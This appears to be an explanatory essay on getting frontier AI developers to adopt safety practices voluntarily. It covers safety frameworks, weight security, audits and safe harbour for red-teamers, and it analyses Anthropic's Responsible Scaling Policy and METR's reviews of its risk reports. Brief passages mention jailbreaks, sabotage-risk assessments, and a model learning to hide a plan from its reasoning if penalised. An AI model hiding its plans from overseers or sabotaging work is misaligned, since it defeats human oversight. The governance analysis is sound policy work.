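# How to get AI companies to adopt recommended governance practices voluntarily

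## What companies are asked to do, and why they may decline

A small number of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Researchers, institutes and governments recommend that these companies adopt certain governance practices, which are rules or routines for controlling the risk from their models. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it and letting an outside body inspect the company's safety work. Most of these practices began without legal force, so companies could decline to adopt them. AI governance, the field that studies the rules and institutions around AI, includes the question of how to get companies to adopt them anyway.

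The companies at issue are called frontier developers because they build models at or near the highest level of capability. The group changes over time. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave examples of frontier models from eight companies as of March 2025: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Tencent and xAI. California's SB 53 (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier developer more precisely, as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law's heavier duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

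### The recommended practices

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) lists more than thirty techniques for managing risk from AI, from bug bounties to red lines. Institutes and governments repeatedly ask frontier developers to adopt eight practices.

- Risk assessment before release: the company tests a model for dangerous abilities before customers get it. In May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also agreed to let the US government test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).
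- Safety frameworks: the company publishes a policy on which model abilities trigger which safeguards. The core of most frameworks is the if-then commitment. If a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, for instance, then the company will have stated security measures and monitoring in place.
- System cards and risk reports: a system card comes out with a particular model and reports its tests and safeguards. A risk report comes out periodically and judges the overall risk from the company's models. Anthropic issued one in February 2026, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed its section on automated research.
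- Security of model weights: weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine what a model produces. A thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The research organisation RAND grades protection in five levels, and Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, notes that the top level would mean tighter access to hardware and software and more vetting of staff.
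- Third-party audits: an outside body checks whether the company meets a stated standard. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reserves the term for verification with "deep, secure access to non-public information", which rules out most current outside assessments, since they rely on public products and documents.
- Incident reporting: the company tells an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. SB 53 sets a limit of 15 days, or 24 hours where someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
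- Whistleblower protection: staff can raise concerns without losing their jobs over it. Microsoft's framework offers existing reporting channels, anonymity and protection from retaliation, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) records.
- Board oversight: a committee of directors watches over risk management. Six companies promised a board committee to evaluate auditors' reports in a White House accord of September 2026, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

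The recommendations come from several sources. METR introduced the idea of a safety framework in 2023. Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, singled out whistleblower protection, third-party evaluation and the reporting of harmful events. Bengio and colleagues, whose advisory panel was nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations, describe the practices without recommending them.

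### What the experts agreed on in 2023

Much of the confidence that these are the right practices comes from a survey conducted in spring 2023, a few months before any company had published a safety framework. For *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) invited 92 experts, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, and 51 responded. Of these, 25 worked at AI companies, 13 in academia and 13 in civil society. They rated 50 statements about what "AGI labs" should do, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). "AGI labs" meant companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks), as well as Microsoft and Meta.

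Respondents agreed with nearly all the statements. On average, 85.2% agreed with a statement and 4.6% disagreed, and the mean rating was 1.39. Risk assessment before release and third-party audits of models each had 98% agreement, and incident reporting had a mean rating of 1.7. Support was somewhat weaker for a board risk committee and for security on a par with intelligence agencies, both at 1.4, and for third-party audits of a company's governance, at 1.3. Letting other companies' researchers examine a model before release (0.7) and notifying other companies of a release (0.4) were rated near the bottom. The list did not include whistleblower protection or system cards, each of which one respondent suggested when asked what practices were missing.

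Company employees agreed with the practices more than other respondents did, with a mean of 1.54 against 1.36 for civil society and 1.16 for academia. This makes it hard to attribute slow adoption to a belief inside the companies that the practices are wrong. But company employees may have agreed less than others with the practices that would restrict companies most. They averaged 1.4 on pausing development when dangerous capabilities appear, against 1.9 for the other respondents, and 0.5 on notifying a government before release, against 1.5 for academics. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the groups were small, so this is weak evidence.

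Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording raised agreement, and they acknowledge that their list of experts probably favoured people they already knew. The statements also gave no dates, so "should" could mean now or in five years. A more serious limit for predicting voluntary adoption is that no statement mentioned what a company would have to give up to adopt a practice. Employees could endorse audits anonymously without ever telling their executives to delay a launch for one.

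In a later survey comparing 27 measures, 76 specialists in fields from AI safety to critical infrastructure favored a similar top group: reporting incidents and sharing security information, and conducting risk assessments and outside audits before release. All of these measures drew more than 60% agreement in each of four risk areas. So the recommendations have been fairly stable, and the open problem is getting companies to follow them.

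### What "voluntary" covers

A practice counts as voluntary here if no law requires it when the company adopts it. This covers quite different situations.

The most voluntary practices are those a company adopts on its own initiative, as Anthropic did in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic did not have to write the policy, and nobody could stop it from changing the text later.

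Companies can go a step further by making a public pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish safety frameworks, and four more joined afterwards. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Breaking a pledge carries no penalty, but outsiders can compare the company's conduct with what it promised. The Seoul text's transparency clause, which Belfield quotes, exempts whatever would "divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit", and in practice the company decides what is disproportionate.

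Some formally voluntary arrangements feel less than voluntary to companies. Since August 2026, US developers have been able to give the government a model to review for up to 30 days before release. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration does not plan to publish the rules, and that Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the scheme a "de facto licensing regime". The scheme does not appear to cover companies that release their model weights openly, and some in the industry worry that customers will therefore prefer closed models that look "government-approved".

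A voluntary code can also help companies comply with a law. The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, and its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, shows signatories how to meet them. Companies may decline to sign the code, but they must still obey the Act. Bengio and colleagues count more than two dozen signatories by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

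The last option in the range is codification, which turns an existing practice into a legal duty, as California's SB 53 does. In the AGORA text, the legislature finds that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" the publishing of safety frameworks as best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or sufficiently. The law therefore requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, but lets them decide much of its content, including how strict it is. For example, a developer must describe its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risk, but the section on frameworks does not require an audit.

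An approaching law also makes it harder to tell whether companies are acting voluntarily. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines neared, though some lacked numerical thresholds or genuinely independent audits. Not all of that activity can be credited to goodwill or to the campaigns running at the same time.

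### Why a company may decline

The most obvious reason for a company to decline a safeguard is that it pays the whole cost and receives only part of the benefit. Bengio and colleagues describe this as a market failure. Many of the people an AI system might harm are neither its developer nor its customers, and a developer has less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

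A company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. The American review scheme could delay a launch by up to 30 days, and Nolan notes reports that the company's own employees would have limited access to the model while officials examine it. A developer that already uses the model for its own work would therefore lose some of that use as well as launching later.

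Schuett and colleagues also held a workshop with 21 participants during their survey and asked what stood in the way of best practices. Some answers concerned gaps in knowledge, such as the lack of agreed criteria for an audit. Others concerned competitive and legal pressures. A company might give up profit for safety only if the others did too, or might reason that if it does not build the technology first, someone less responsible will. Cooperation between competitors could break antitrust law, and risks that a company discloses could be used as evidence against it in a lawsuit. The possibility of a lawsuit is a problem for system cards and risk reports, which are worth publishing only if they are candid.

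Companies may also object to the paperwork and to revealing secrets. Belfield argues persuasively that the paperwork is a minor burden, because companies already hold most of the information he would have them share before a training run, and writing it up costs a small fraction of the run itself. The concern about secrets is harder to dismiss. Competitors can use training dates and computing budgets to infer when a model will launch and what it cost, so Belfield would send some of this material only to governments.

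### The adoption condition

These considerations fit into one inequality. Let c be the cost of a practice to the company, b the safety benefit that the company itself receives from adopting it, and r any reward from outside, such as customers, a better reputation or easier compliance with a law. The company adopts if

b + r > c.

In this example with invented numbers, two competing companies each decide whether to adopt a practice. Each adoption subtracts c = 3 from the adopter's payoff and adds b = 2 to both companies' payoffs, because a disaster at either one would damage the whole industry. If both adopt, each gains 2 + 2 − 3 = 1. If only one adopts, it ends up with 2 − 3 = −1, while its rival gains 2 without adopting. If neither adopts, both stay at 0.

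| The company's choice | Payoff if the rival adopts | Payoff if the rival declines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decline | 2 | 0 |
| Adopt, no outside reward | 1 | −1 |
| Adopt, outside reward r = 2 | 3 | 1 |

Without a reward, a company does better by 1 if it declines, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore decline and get 0, although each would get 1 if both adopted. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. With two companies, it arises whenever c lies between b and 2b, so that the practice is worth its cost to the pair but not to either company alone. With an outside reward of 2, a company does better by 1 if it adopts, whatever its rival does. Any reward above c − b, which is 1 here, would be enough.

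A company's choice can change if the cost c falls or r rises. The cost falls when someone else does the design work, for example by writing a template framework or a testing method that companies can reuse. SB 53 lowers it a little by letting a developer put the required disclosures into a system card it would publish anyway. Customers, investors, staff, the press and governments can raise r. A government can also fine companies for declining, which has the same effect on the choice as a reward for adopting.

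The remaining way is to make each company's adoption conditional on its rival's, through a promise that takes effect only if both sign. A company that signs gets 1 if its rival also signs and 0 if it doesn't, while a company that refuses gets 0 either way. A company therefore loses nothing by signing, and no outside reward is needed.

All of this assumes that everyone can see who has adopted, and that is the model's most important omission. Suppose that a company can announce a practice, skip the work and collect the reward until someone finds out. Let q be the chance that an auditor exposes the false claim, in which case the company loses the reward. Compared with openly declining, faking then brings (1 − q)r and real adoption brings b + r − c. Real adoption is the better choice only if

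qr > c − b.

With the numbers above, the auditor has to catch more than half of all false claims. Doubling the reward to 4 lowers the required rate to a quarter. If q is zero, no reward is large enough, because a company that fakes the practice also collects the reward. The conditional promise fails too, because a company that cannot check on its rival has no reason to believe the condition holds.

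The value of q depends on the practice, and is probably low for practices that happen inside the company. Anyone can see whether a company has published a framework, but very few people can see how well it guards its weights or whether it ran its tests as described. Some outside assessments use private information, but *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that developers can substantially influence their timing, scope and publication. Bengio and colleagues found no standardised external audits of compliance with safety frameworks.

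The model also treats adoption as yes or no, whereas the twelve frameworks METR compared vary in what they include. All twelve contain some safeguards on releasing an AI model and some form of accountability, but only nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. A promise to halt development, which a third of the companies left out, may be the most burdensome commitment in such a framework.

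Several other simplifications matter. The two companies are equal in size, while real developers differ in how much delay they can tolerate. They choose once, while real companies watch each other for years. The benefit b is known, although Bengio and colleagues report that evidence on how well these practices work remains limited. The table omits people outside the industry, who may have the most to gain, so a practice could fail the adoption condition and still be well worth adopting for society as a whole. Published game-theoretic models of AI competition relax some of these assumptions.

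There are six main views on how to get companies to adopt these practices. One is that a single company should adopt the stricter practice first to lead its competitors to match it. Another is that research institutes should design the practices and review the results, which lowers c and raises q. Supporters of public scoring and campaigns want to make a poor record embarrassing enough that customers, recruits and the company's own staff react to it. Others expect insurers, investors and large customers to reward safety financially. A fifth view is that governments can broker promises among all the leading companies at once, which is the nearest thing in practice to conditional adoption. The last is that only law will work, because legal penalties also apply to companies that would never have volunteered.

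## Relying on one company to go first

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), on 19 September 2023. Anthropic (2026) says its goal is to offer an example that others might draw on. Eleven other companies have since published frameworks, so the RSP is the best available test of whether one company can get the rest to adopt a practice by adopting it first.

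### The case for setting an example

Holden Karnofsky has made the fullest argument for this approach. He worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea of a safety framework and pitch it to companies, began advising Anthropic on its policy about a year later, and joined the company in January 2025. His essay *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, works through one if-then commitment in detail.

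In his example, the "tripwire", the ability that triggers the safeguards, is being able to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. He suggests reading "substantial" as more than 10%, and imagines someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The company tests its models to see how close they are to the tripwire. Once a model has this ability, the company may release it only in ways that reliably stop determined users from getting such advice, and may store it only where terrorists are highly unlikely to steal the weights. A company that can't do both should neither release nor keep the model, which probably means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

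A promise like this is fairly easy to sign, because people who think the danger is remote expect to pay for little more than the tests, while people who think it is close expect real safeguards soon. If companies can release powerful models only with strong safeguards, they have a reason to compete at building those safeguards, which Karnofsky calls a "race to the top". The first adopters find out which tests and safeguards are practical, which lowers the cost for later adopters. Customers and the press can also cite their example when criticizing companies that do less.

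Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment essay gives a rough timetable: a year or two of voluntary promises, then formal standards and outside audits, then regulation based on whatever had worked. He never argued that example would be enough, and he wrote that in the long run nobody should expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

Anthropic's own account of what it was trying to do came later. When it released version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic (2026) listed four mechanisms by which it had hoped the original would work:

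- An internal forcing function: if staff had to have certain safeguards ready before training or launching a model, they would build them faster.
- A race to the top: other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or inform laws.
- Consensus about risks: when a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic would put its own safeguards in place and use its evidence to persuade other companies and governments to act.
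- Preparation for joint action: some later safeguards, such as withstanding misuse by states, would probably be beyond any single company, and Anthropic hoped that governments would be ready to coordinate by then.

The forcing function would be worth having even if no competitor ever followed. The other mechanisms depend on people outside Anthropic.

### What the policy changed inside Anthropic

The evidence is best for the forcing function, although it comes from insiders. The original RSP set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that get stricter as models become more capable. Anthropic activated the third level, ASL-3, for relevant models in May 2025. ASL-3's main defence against misuse is classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block material that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

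Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that without something much like the RSP, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules). His explanation is mostly organisational. Engineers had to build the classifiers into production systems and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to handle complaints from customers whose harmless requests were blocked, rule on exemptions, and make sure that partners offering the model on their own platforms ran the same checks. All these people had other priorities and their own opinions about what was dangerous. A public goal backed by the leadership gave them a reason to cooperate and one executive a reason to keep asking them to.

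This is believable partly because Karnofsky is so unsure about the rest. He doubts whether jailbreak resistance on these few topics deserved so much effort. He calls the security results mixed, because staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 was supposed to stop sophisticated insiders, and the focus on stolen weights may have taken effort away from duller improvements. At the higher levels, the forcing function largely stopped working. Staff understood those levels to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that in time without something close to a pause. He concluded that a public goal drives work when it is ambitious but achievable. If he is right, a company that goes first can show that a safeguard is practical only if it can adopt that safeguard without other companies doing the same.

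Anthropic judges that the attempt to build consensus mostly failed. Its models began to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. The company had expected a threshold to be a clear event it could point to, but it found what it calls a "zone of ambiguity". Governments also acted more slowly than it had hoped.

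### How frameworks spread

METR, then called ARC Evals, explained the concept to the public a week after Anthropic's policy came out. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits much of the intellectual content to the researcher Paul Christiano. It asks a developer to specify five things:

- limits, meaning which dangerous abilities would make it unsafe to continue;
- protections against those abilities;
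- evaluations that would catch the warning signs;
- the response if the protections fall behind, including a pause;
- accountability, so that outsiders can tell whether the company is doing what it promised.

METR hoped more than one developer would adopt a reasonably strong policy within a few months. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. By December 2025, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA had also published policies, bringing the total to twelve, including Anthropic's. Williams and Freund, researchers at the institute GovAI, counted the same total in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* in March 2026.

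The three earliest frameworks had similar structures but used different terms. OpenAI graded risk from low to critical and would release a model only if its risk after safeguards was medium or below. Anthropic used safety levels. Google DeepMind used "Critical Capability Levels", but as Karnofsky noted in 2024, the first version of its framework did not specify which safeguards went with which level and left the company to decide case by case.

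Later adopters were more selective. The table rearranges METR's comparison of the twelve frameworks to show which companies left out what.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguards on release | 12 | None |
| Accountability | 12 | None |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | None |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
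| Conditions for halting release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

Only six frameworks have all nine elements: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. Cohere's has four and focuses more on malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination than on catastrophes, so the count of twelve includes some very different documents.

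Two of the elements that every company included cost little. A process for updating the policy costs almost nothing, and "accountability" here can mean no more than an intention to set up oversight. Conditions for halting work cost more and are less common, which is roughly consistent with the adoption condition. Weight security is expensive, but eleven companies promise it. This still fits the condition, because weight security protects a company's most valuable property from theft, which makes the company's own benefit b unusually large. The table shows whether an element is present but not how strict it is, and the entry for Anthropic predates February 2026, when the company dropped its commitment to pause.

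### Imitation, advisers and government requests

Anthropic credits the RSP with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI took three months, which fits that description, but Google DeepMind took eight. Williams and Freund also write that many companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's. But the order of adoption can't show whether the other companies imitated Anthropic or all of them responded to a common cause, and there were at least two common causes.

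Several AI companies heard the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies from the same small group of advisers at about the same time, so some of them might have adopted it whoever went first. METR was already consulting "several parties" about such policies when it published its post on them. Karnofsky wrote in 2024 that until then he had mostly worked on the idea in private, for instance by encouraging companies to adopt it, and he thanked people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, METR and the UK's AI Safety Institute for discussions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) recognises other organisations for publishing Responsible Scaling Policies, but links to METR's post rather than Anthropic's policy, which is weak evidence that OpenAI was drawing on METR's proposal more than following Anthropic. Shared staff probably mattered less than shared advisers, since Karnofsky, the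 clearest case of someone who moved between these organisations, joined Anthropic after the first three frameworks were out.

The British government was the other common cause. Before its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, it asked leading companies to describe their safety policies in nine areas, the first of which was "responsible capability scaling". The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) was published on 27 October, less than six weeks after the RSP, and links to answers from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In a companion document, the government explained that responsible scaling involves setting risk thresholds in advance and committing to specific measures for each, which is the core of an RSP.

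In its own documents, OpenAI mostly credits governments. Its answer to the British request, summarised in AGORA's *OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (2023), said the Preparedness Framework was under development and presented the company's work as progress on voluntary commitments from July 2023. The finished framework refers to the same commitments. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) listed the framework as progress on promises made at the Bletchley and Seoul summits. This evidence isn't conclusive, since a company has obvious reasons to credit a government rather than a rival.

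A government request explains the nine later frameworks even better. All of them appeared after the Seoul pledge, which set a deadline of February 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *Conference on frontier AI safety frameworks*. Some of these companies may have copied Anthropic's text, but they also had a deadline to meet.

Anthropic's example still mattered. The governments had to get the idea from somewhere, and METR's post, as edited that October, cites Anthropic's announcement along with a speech by the British technology secretary and a press release from a California state senator. Most likely, METR and its collaborators supplied the idea, Anthropic showed that a leading company would publicly adopt it, and governments asked the other companies to do the same. The British government could still have made its request without Anthropic, but it would have had no working policy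 to use as an example. Anthropic's example probably led companies to adopt frameworks sooner and to make them more alike, but it is much harder to argue that each company adopted one because Anthropic had.

Better evidence for a race to the top would be a competitor copying a costly safeguard that no government had requested. The closest evidence is Anthropic's statement that some companies now run bioweapon classifiers similar to its own. Anthropic doesn't name them, and they may have been following their own frameworks rather than copying Anthropic.

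If much of the RSP's influence came through governments, its value depends on what governments do with it. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to have frameworks, but Karnofsky sees no law close to requiring specific ambitious safeguards, or a pause under stated conditions. In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong, one defender of the original RSP wrote that the case for it had depended heavily on regulation that now looked extremely unlikely. A critic argued that the approach had been a wasteful detour, and estimated that around 60% of the talent and funding in AI safety had moved into evaluations and conditional commitments, when people could have been urging governments to slow AI development directly. Another participant thought the critic overstated the shift, and Karnofsky answered that he had seen even less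 political appetite for an immediate slowdown. The 60% figure is a guess, but persuading one company to go first does take effort that could go into other routes.

### Competing on practice instead of text

Karnofsky has since changed his mind about how a race to the top works. He used to expect companies to compete over the wording of their policies, and that wording to improve their conduct. He now expects many companies to adopt loosely worded policies, a few to do good work because some of their employees believe in it, and the others to match the visible parts of that work. He says how hard the others try will depend on how worried people are about AI.

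Version 3.0 of the RSP, which he led, follows this thinking. It added risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of safety goals that Anthropic grades itself on but does not treat as binding. In April 2026 the company announced that it had met two of these goals by launching research projects on unusually strong security and completing an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards.

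Anthropic also added a promise to keep up with competitors whose safeguards are better. Under the current wording, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the promise applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguard reduces one of Anthropic's priority risks significantly better than Anthropic's own does, and when Anthropic could match it at comparable or lower effort or cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard", though it will not necessarily delay a model to do so.

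A reliable promise of this kind could change a competitor's decision. In the earlier example with two companies, a company that knows its rival will match it gets 1 by adopting and 0 by declining, so going first is the better choice. Anthropic's clause is much weaker, because Anthropic judges the evidence, the improvement and the cost for itself, and a "significant effort" could take a long time to produce anything.

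Two other clauses do require delay, but only for models that could automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall standard and delay its model until it does.

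Williams and Freund welcome the matching clause and encourage other companies to copy it, but Karnofsky regards such promises mainly as a signal of intentions. A company can rarely tell how good its competitors' safeguards are or what their unreleased models can do.

A more direct test of Karnofsky's revised theory is whether competitors will copy the risk reports and roadmaps. In March 2026, Williams and Freund wrote that no other frontier company gave such a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. That was only weeks after Anthropic's first risk report, so it is weak evidence about whether others would follow. They hoped that others would, but worried that some would use the dropped pause commitment as an excuse to weaken their own promises without offering anything in return. If a company does follow, it may also be hard to tell why. As they point out, California's SB 53 and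 the European code of practice already expect developers to report much of the same information, so a competitor's risk report could be a response to those expectations as much as to Anthropic's example.

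## Research institutes as designers and reviewers

Companies may be reluctant to copy a practice associated with a competitor. An outside research institute can offer the same practice without that disadvantage, which may be why OpenAI's first framework cited METR's proposal instead of Anthropic's policy. Supporters of this approach expect companies to adopt a practice when a trusted outside body makes it specific and easy to copy and backs it with evidence.

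In the adoption condition, an institute's design work lowers c and its checks raise q. Its evidence that a safeguard works can also correct a company's underestimate of the benefit b.

Beth Barnes, who founded METR, describes a more modest role than this, in which METR supplies evidence for others to act on. Discussing Anthropic's new policy in 2026, she wrote that METR tries to keep assessing how dangerous current and near-future AI systems are, and that it aims "to explain not persuade". She suggested that better information could help governments act well if they become more willing to act, that outside reviewers might find problems a company missed, and that near-disasters would be more likely to become public and get a proper analysis. Another participant in the discussion couldn't see how METR's best-known work, measuring how long a task AI models can complete, would make the world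 safer.

### Security levels for model weights

RAND's security levels are probably the clearest case of companies adopting an institute's specification. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav et al., 2024) describes 38 ways to steal a model's weights and grades a company's defences by the attackers they should stop.

| Security level | Attackers the company should be able to stop |
| --- | --- |
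| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts |
| 3 | Cybercrime groups and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable state agencies |
| 5 | Operations those agencies treat as a top priority |

Each level comes with a list of measures, so a security team doesn't have to start from nothing. The scale also lets a company publicly state a security target without publishing details that would help a thief. Google DeepMind has attached RAND levels to capability thresholds in its framework since February 2025. Anthropic's earlier policy had an "ASL-4 security standard", which Williams and Freund treat as equivalent to RAND's level 4.

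The companies have been much slower to promise the upper levels than to use the vocabulary. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) moved level 4 from the company's own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. The recommendation applies once a model could significantly help an expert-backed team make new kinds of biological weapon, or could automate the work of top research teams. Anthropic itself promised to maintain its existing ASL-3 protections and to research stronger security. In 2024 RAND's researchers expected level 5 to take at least five years and help from national security agencies, and in 2026 Karnofsky thought it still wasn't possible.

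An institute can therefore remove most of the cost of designing a standard, but almost none of the cost of meeting it. For defences against state agencies, the cost of meeting the standard is nearly all of c. The scale still has some value when no company meets its top level, because outsiders can see how far a company's promise falls short of what the company itself recommends.

RAND's later report *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) studies seven American compliance regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and compares four options for getting AI companies to adopt security standards. It rates self-regulation with government help "low" for both the security it would achieve and the likelihood of compliance. An industry-run certificate scores "medium-low" on both, and a security condition on sales to the federal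 government scores "medium". Standards enforced by law score "high" but would burden companies most. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried the options on AI companies.

The industry certificate is the most relevant option for an institute. A developer would register its model, assess itself and undergo an outside audit. A committee would then decide whether to certify it, list the result in a public registry and withdraw the certificate if standards slipped. Customers could then check a company's RAND level instead of relying on the company's own description.

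### A safe harbour for outside researchers

In March 2024 Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed a practice that would cost companies far less money. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* points out that the rules against misuse in companies' terms of service also forbid many of the tests a researcher would run to find out whether misuse is possible. A researcher who tries to get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot risks losing the account and perhaps being sued.

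The paper asked companies for a legal promise not to sue people who do safety research in good faith and follow rules on disclosing what they find, and a technical promise not to suspend those researchers' accounts. A company could carry out the technical promise by letting an independent body vet researchers or by offering a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support. The legal promise was easy to draft because software companies had given similar assurances to security researchers for years.

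Companies have responded piecemeal. Anthropic in 2024 and OpenAI in 2025 started programmes that pay selected outsiders to break their defences against biological misuse. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes of this kind for many companies, published a standard safe-harbour statement for AI research that any company can adopt. The European code of practice went further, because signatories to its safety chapter promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against independent evaluators who test a model and publish their findings under certain conditions.

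These responses mostly leave out the researchers the proposal was meant to protect, those whom the company did not choose. The paid programmes let the company pick both the participants and the topic, and the European promise covers evaluators to whom a signatory gives access. Companies do face a real difficulty, because a scientist's request for weapon instructions looks much the same as a terrorist's. Vetting by an outside body would help, but the company would lose control over who tests its models and what they publish, which is probably the main drawback of a safe harbour for it.

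Some practices only require a company to refrain from something. One example is the norm against penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning. Researchers inside and outside the companies support this norm because a penalty may teach the model to hide a plan instead of dropping it. Following the norm places little burden on a company, but outsiders can rarely check whether it has complied.

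### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside review of a company's risk report began as a pilot in which METR (2025) examined Anthropic's argument that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low. Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts and answered follow-up questions, and both the report and the review went through several revisions. METR acknowledged that the process wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game it.

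Version 3.0 of the RSP turned this into a procedure that other companies could copy. Within a week of sending a risk report to its board, Anthropic gives the reviewer a version with only legally necessary redactions and asks the reviewer to comment publicly within 30 days. The comments address whether the information is adequate, whether the analysis is rigorous, where the reviewer disagrees, how the risk could be reduced, and whether the redactions in the public version are reasonable. Anthropic called the practice an experiment and committed to it only for reports that cover "highly capable" models and have significant redactions. The company's executives, board and trust decide whether a report meets those conditions.

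METR's reviews in 2026 went beyond that minimum. In March, METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report. It found the report's evidence inadequate to show that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, and would probably have disagreed with that conclusion from the report alone. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff's use of the model, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as negative. METR published its original review next to an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, so readers could see what had changed.

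The autumn reviews concerned a more consequential claim, which Anthropic made in its August public risk report, that AI had substantially sped up the company's research but had not yet doubled its pace. Anthropic's policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises the threshold as met when the company observes or expects progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause.

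The private version of the report gave a less certain estimate. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), it put the central estimate just below two and described this as more likely too high than too low, but also described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

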